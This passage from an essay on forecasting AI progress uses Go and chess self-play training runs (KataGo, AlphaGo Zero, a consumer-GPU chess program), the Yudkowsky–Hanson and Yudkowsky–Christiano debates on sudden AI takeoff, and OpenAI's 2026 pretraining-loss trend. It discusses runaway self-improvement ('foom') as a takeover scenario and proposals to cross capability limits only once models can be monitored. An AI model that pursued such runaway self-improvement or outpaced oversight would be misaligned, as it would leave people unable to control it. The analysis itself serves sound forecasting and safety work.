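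Extending the logarithmic line from day 117 would still have given wrong forecasts. Over the next four weeks, while the developers experimented with data from outside the run, the 40-block network gained 3 points and ended up more than 60 points below the line. The developers then cut the learning rate twice, and in less than 12 days the network gained 229 points and finished about 140 points above the line. According to the project's history, the jump came from the cuts, not the outside data.

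In November 2020, KataGo moved to volunteers' computers, as Leela Zero had before. The public run continued from the end of the 2020 run and is still going. By autumn 2026, according to the KataGo training site, 1,520 people had contributed more than 106 million games, about 25 times as many as in the 19-day run. The site doesn't list a total in chip-years, and the contributors' hardware varies too widely to calculate one from the number of games.

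The network's design has changed several times. The developers adopted a 60-block network for self-play in January 2022. A year later they released an 18-block design that was about as strong but faster. In August 2026 they began switching self-play to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In September they reported that training was healthy, but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems they were still trying to fix.

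These changes make the public rating graph harder to read. The site compares networks that search the same number of positions, which favours large, slow networks. By the site's estimate, doubling a network's speed adds 150 to 250 Elo points on the same hardware. A faster network of equal quality, like the 18-block one, can therefore play much better on an ordinary computer but barely show an improvement on the graph. Ratings may also be slightly inflated, according to the site, because the networks play only each other.

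### Self-play chess on eight consumer GPUs

KataGo's efficiency gains might be specific to Go. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tried several of KataGo's ideas in chess, training an AlphaZero-style program from random weights for 2.5 days on eight RTX 4070 SUPER gaming cards. The run used 0.055 GPU-years, cost $43.20 in rent and produced 3.25 million games.

With 100,000 simulations per move, the program scored 53% against Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 positions per move, which corresponds to 3,251 Elo on Braun's scale. AlphaZero's run took 2.3 TPU-years to pass Stockfish, about forty times as many chip-years as this program's run, but the two milestones are very different. In AlphaZero's match, Stockfish had hours of thinking time and examined 60 million positions a second, a speed at which 200,000 positions take 1/300 of a second. Braun estimates that the program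 is roughly 400 points below the top of the Stockfish 13 scale. The $43.20 also excludes development and testing.

KataGo's mixture of fast and full searches did not help Braun in chess. Braun gave a quarter of moves 600 simulations and the rest 150, so the fast searches took 43% of the search effort but provided no move probabilities to learn from. The extra games helped less than in Go, because chess games are shorter and their results are already easier to learn. The mixture also left the GPUs underused, because once the fast searches had finished, the full searches filled only 86 of the 320 places in each batch. Braun went back to searching every move equally.

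Starting with a small network did carry over to chess, though Braun had to correct the test for switching to the larger one. Braun first based the switch on training loss, much as Wu had done, but this once promoted a network about 270 points weaker than the one it replaced. The larger network had trained for longer on the same data, so it fitted the data better without playing better. After that, Braun required a new network to play about as well as the old one or better in two matches in a row.

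Reducing computation may also save little or no time. A method for stopping searches early removed about 14% of simulations but made the training cycle only 3% faster, because much of the search ran while the program was waiting for training. A smaller network, with 112 channels per layer, needed less arithmetic than one with 128 but evaluated fewer positions per second. A simple formula for converting operations into GPU-hours would have been wrong in both cases.

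Progress eventually stalled. In a later continuation of the run, the average rating rose by only 3 points between the first and second halves of a nine-hour period. A larger network caught up with the smaller one but didn't clearly surpass it. Braun expects a big further improvement to need a change of method, such as more search during self-play or a much larger network.

### Forecasts from another project's run

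In early 2019, a forecast based on ELF OpenGo's compute would have overestimated the time KataGo needed to reach the same strength by a factor of about 50, even though the game, the type of chip and the final size of the network were the same. ELF OpenGo took 74 GPU-years, which would have meant 2.7 years on KataGo's 27 GPUs. KataGo took 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. When ELF OpenGo had used that much compute, it had been training for about six hours and had completed less than 2% of its minibatches.

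Knowing the effect of each method would have improved the prediction. Someone who had Wu's two-day tests and divided ELF OpenGo's compute by 9.1 would have predicted 8 GPU-years, or about 110 days. That is still almost six times too long, but close enough to show that a project of KataGo's size could succeed within a year. Each test took about 40 GPU-days, a tiny fraction of ELF OpenGo's compute.

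KataGo's own previous runs would have predicted its training time much better than ELF OpenGo. The February 2019 run took seven days to reach its final level, and the next run, which lasted 19 days, reached that level in half the time. The run after that was about 1.5 times as fast as the 19-day run. The developers improved the methods between runs, but by much less than the difference between ELF OpenGo and KataGo.

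In some fields, efficiency improves regularly enough to forecast. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving every 16 months. At that pace, a fiftyfold saving would take about seven and a half years. KataGo achieved one within months of ELF OpenGo's run. However, the AlexNet trend tracks the best results from a whole field over seven years, while ELF OpenGo was one project that aimed to copy AlphaZero, not to save computing. A forecaster could reasonably have expected a large saving in Go without knowing when it would come.

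The size of such a saving also depends on the exact milestone chosen. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the factor of 44 would have been 30. Tian and colleagues suspect that half of ELF OpenGo's training would have given similar strength. A run of that length would have taken about 44 GPU-years, and KataGo's saving would have been a factor of about 30 instead of 50.

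## What the speed of these runs was taken to show about sudden capability

AlphaGo Zero's speed became evidence in an older dispute about whether AI might overtake people suddenly. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson online. Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it outstripped the rest of the world, which both call "foom". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades.

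### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's reply

In October 2017, the month DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the program supported his side. The argument has three premises:

- People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries. AlphaGo Zero discarded all of it and was stronger after three days. On Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky understood it, accumulated knowledge should have been a barrier to such rapid gains.
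- A simpler design did it. AlphaGo Zero had one network where AlphaGo had two, and no hand-made features. Hanson had doubted that design mattered much compared with knowledge of the field and specialised parts from many companies.
- In two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, and they did it without redesigning themselves. Very fast gains therefore don't require self-improvement, which had been central to Yudkowsky's case in 2008.

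Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

That admission limits how far the event can favour his view, since evidence supports one view over another only if it was more likely under the first. Suppose gains this fast had a 10% chance if Yudkowsky was right and a 5% chance if Hanson was. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should then favour Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1, which is a real shift but far from conclusive.

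Hanson replied that he had always accepted that a program could improve quickly at one task, but doubted that one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's many simple, general tools that give superhuman results on narrow tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data. In his experience of software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and the details of those combinations matter more than the overall design. He therefore thought that evidence about broad systems would have to come from broad systems, such as the human brain or a future AI with a similar range.

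Some readers objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than just another tool, because a single general method had replaced the many Go-specific parts that older programs needed. This is a fair point about Go, but it doesn't show that the same would happen in a field without fixed rules and a clear winner.

Language models now provide some of the evidence that Hanson asked for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness one much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large dataset. This supports Yudkowsky's premise about simple designs, and does so for systems far broader than a Go program. It is weaker evidence on whether one project can get far ahead of all the others. In a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo saw the same pattern in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but estimated that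 GPT-3 had been only a year or two ahead of its rivals.

### The premises and the training curves

Whether AlphaGo Zero's gains were sudden depends on what a forecaster would have known beforehand.

| Forecast | What the forecaster has | What the training curves show |
|---|---|---|
| Within the run | Early checkpoints of the same run | Steady enough progress for a rough short-range forecast |
| From earlier runs | Finished self-play runs with similar methods | Useful if the methods stay the same; DeepMind had such runs, but outsiders did not |
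| Before any run of this kind | Ratings of older Go programs | Nothing, because no curve existed yet |

Yudkowsky's premise about human knowledge concerns where AlphaGo Zero started and how fast it improved. The training curves confirm that it improved quickly, passing AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours. But they also show that someone watching the checkpoints would have predicted this at least a few hours ahead.

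By one estimate of games played, AlphaGo Zero learned more slowly than a single human player but faster than centuries of human players combined. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post estimated that a serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years completes about 44,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its three-day run, about 110 times as many. The same commenter put the total for all human players at around five trillion games, roughly a million times AlphaGo Zero's total. Other commenters replied that counting games misses much of how people learn, since they also solve problems and discuss games with each other.

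Human knowledge of Go was still useful to a program. KataGo's Go-specific methods reduced the computing it needed by a factor of about 2.6. AlphaGo Zero shows only that a program with enough computing can do without such knowledge.

Testing the premise about simpler design requires changing the design while keeping everything else the same, and a training curve can't do this because it follows only one design. DeepMind ran such a test in the AlphaGo Zero paper and found that a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. These were large gains, but KataGo's ninefold saving came from six groups of changes, none of which saved more than a factor of 1.65. Hanson had written in an earlier post on Overcoming Bias that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with a few large ones. KataGo fits that description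 well, even though its improvements arrived together and the total was large.

Yudkowsky suggested that other groups couldn't easily build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise or both. If so, the barrier was low, since Facebook's prototype beat top professionals 20–0 about six months later, and KataGo matched ELF OpenGo's final model the following year on fewer than 30 GPUs.

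AlphaGo Zero improved its own training data but not its learning method, which stayed as DeepMind's programmers had written it. Yudkowsky is right that improving the data was enough for a very fast rise in playing strength, but the rise slowed sharply in the second half of the three-day run. A foom (runaway self-improvement) would require a feedback loop that speeds up, or at least doesn't slow down so soon, and the curves contain no example of one.

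Forecasting from one game to another was also difficult, and AlphaGo Zero's smooth curve could not have settled a disagreement about chess in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. The user Zvi thought the method should work in chess with almost no changes and wouldn't have been shocked if it crushed the best programs. The user gjm, who knew of an earlier attempt with neural networks, expected conventional engines like Stockfish to win on equal hardware because they search so much faster. After DeepMind published AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish that December, gjm pointed out that the hardware had been far from equal and estimated that Stockfish with as much processing power might have won.

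### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Go progress

Yudkowsky discussed Go again in September 2021, in a written discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects AI to change the world gradually, though still fast. Yudkowsky had treated AlphaGo as an event that should have surprised someone with Christiano's view. Christiano disagreed and tried to measure how surprising it was.

He compared DeepMind's programs with the previous trend in Go. Programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. A stone is the extra strength that makes up for one handicap stone at amateur level. By 2012, programs had reached a good amateur level. About four years later, the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones due to more computing during play. By this measure, AlphaGo was close to the trend when it first appeared.

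The later versions of AlphaGo were well ahead of the trend in Go programs. Christiano first put DeepMind's best system about five or six years ahead, then recalculated in Elo. In DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero is about 3,200 points above a program from 2012. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years rather than five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware and allowed for inflated self-play ratings, which left seven to nine years. His final overall estimate was about ten years.

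The next table applies his figures to each of DeepMind's published ratings, without correcting for hardware. It starts from 1,985 points in 2012, which is 3,200 below AlphaGo Zero, and adds 200 points a year.

| Program | Year | Rating | Trend for that year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 2015 | 3,144 | 2,585 | 2.8 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | 3,739 | 2,785 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | 4,858 | 2,985 | 9.4 |
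| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day | 2017 | 5,185 | 2,985 | 11.0 |

More than half of the lead appeared after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. On this trend, a Go program would have reached AlphaGo Lee's strength in late 2020, almost five years later than one actually did. That is a large forecasting error, but much smaller than the gap between three days and several centuries.

Yudkowsky distrusted the measurement in stones because he worried that someone had chosen the scale in hindsight to make the history of Go look predictable. He said Elo was the obvious choice. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 were as strong as claimed, since they might have earned their ranks only under narrow conditions such as fast games. Christiano answered that the graph behind his trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points. Switching to Elo still favoured Yudkowsky,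 because it nearly doubled the estimated lead.

They disagreed more about whether Go was typical of other technologies. Christiano argued that few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind, which left room for a well-funded group to jump ahead. He expected such jumps to become rarer as a technology becomes more valuable, because more people compete to improve it. By 2021 he saw deep learning as a competitive industry of this kind. He conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI grew as AlphaZero's play had, the change would be extremely fast.

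Yudkowsky thinks that smooth inputs don't guarantee smooth results. According to a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a program with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one need not have 95% of its ability. Most of AlphaGo's components already existed, but its predecessors didn't play nearly as well.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised a different objection to Christiano's approach. DeepMind's Elo ratings may well have risen continuously inside its London office, but outsiders couldn't see them, and afterwards someone can always find a measure that forms a straight line. This objection is strong against a trend chosen after the event but weaker against one published beforehand, and at least one such forecast exists. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only about a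 year too early. Progress then slowed, so by 2015, just before AlphaGo, the same method would probably have given a later date. A forecast from the trend in older programs therefore depended heavily on when it was made.

### Go and chess programs over calendar years

These trend estimates rest on poor data. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, draws on a 2013 study by Katja Grace. Her study took some of its ratings from the Go programmer David Fotland, who warned that the early figures were unreliable because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no official ratings. AI Impacts dates the first Go program to 1968, 49 years before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. That period isn't comparable to the three-day run because it covers the progress of a whole field rather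 than the training of one network.

Differences in hardware also complicate the comparison. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots well-publicised games between leading programs and people of known rating. Its maintainer notes that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on 2-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs in October 2015. If we count each CPU as one core, that is about nine doublings. Even at a modest 50 Elo points per doubling, the extra hardware would add about 460 points, or more than two years of progress on Christiano's trend. That could account for most of AlphaGo Fan's lead in the table, though the calculation is rough and leaves out AlphaGo's GPUs.

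Chess has better records because the Swedish Chess Computer Association has tested programs for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If programs usually gain 50 points a year and a new one is 200 points above the trend, that is a four-year jump. Between 1984 and 2018, the association's ratings contained no jump of more than ten years, and progress was regular except for a four-year jump in 2008.

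This fits Christiano's expectation that progress is steadier where more people compete, and by his final estimate Go's break was more than twice as large as the biggest one in chess. But DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so the association couldn't test it. The smooth chess record covers the programs the public could run, and a private program could have been much stronger.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

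A similar dispute arose in November 2026, when OpenAI published a measure of its language models going back to GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The measure, called log-perplexity or loss, averages −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means a typical probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

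In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's tests of 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code. They did the analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the first line from February to November would have given an expected fall of less than 0.02, while the second line fell by about 0.12.

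Each of the 13 points is a different model, with its own size, data and methods, so this break doesn't show whether a forecaster could have predicted any one model from its own early training. The graph resembles a plot of AlphaGo Fan, Lee, Master and Zero by date, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training curve follows one network. Even if each of OpenAI's runs had a smooth, predictable loss curve, the line between finished models could bend because later runs used better methods or more computing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

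The earlier trend was not very straight either, since the slow fitted line averages one large drop and a long flat stretch. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At the fitted pace, a fall of 0.08 should take more than three and a half years, but GPT-4 came out the year after GPT-3.5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss then hardly changed for almost three years, until GPT-5.2.

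*gw's Shortform* (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from around March 2026 combined two years of delayed research. Several larger runs followed quickly because computing power had become available in the meantime. gw presents this as the default that other explanations should have to beat, without claiming it is certain. If it is right, people inside OpenAI who knew about the delay could have expected a rapid catch-up, while outsiders who had only the trend could not.

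The size of the break also depends on the measure. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of measurement, and a change in how newer models divide text may have affected the comparison. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two measures of capability, ECI and MCI, show no such break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Loss doesn't capture that difference, or the gains from later stages of training.

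### Measurement and time to act

Even an accurate forecast is useful only if it leaves time for a decision. Suppose DeepMind had wanted a warning before its three-day run passed AlphaGo Lee, and had set the alarm at AlphaGo Fan's rating, 595 points lower. At 100 points an hour, the alarm would have gone off about six hours before the milestone, or somewhat earlier if progress had already slowed. DeepMind would have produced nearly 60 checkpoints in that time, enough to measure progress often, but it would have had little time to discuss the results. More chips would have shortened the warning further, even if the curve plotted by training step had looked the same.

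A laboratory can remove the time pressure by deciding in advance to stop at a certain rating. Pachocki proposes something similar for language models, with loss as one of the measures. As Kaplan describes the proposal, AI companies would adopt common limits and cross each one only after they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

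How much warning the loss gives of new abilities depends on which trend continues. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and that it expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the pace before February 2026, but less than five months at the later pace.

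Loss is harder to interpret than Elo. Forecasting a Go program's rating also forecasts whom it will beat, but no formula converts loss into particular abilities. In a remark quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Yudkowsky says nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A company could therefore forecast precisely when its next model would reach a loss of 0.70 without knowing what the model would be able to do.

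Most people could not have made even that forecast. The break that Cotra and Denain found dates from February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the figures until 22 November, about nine months later.
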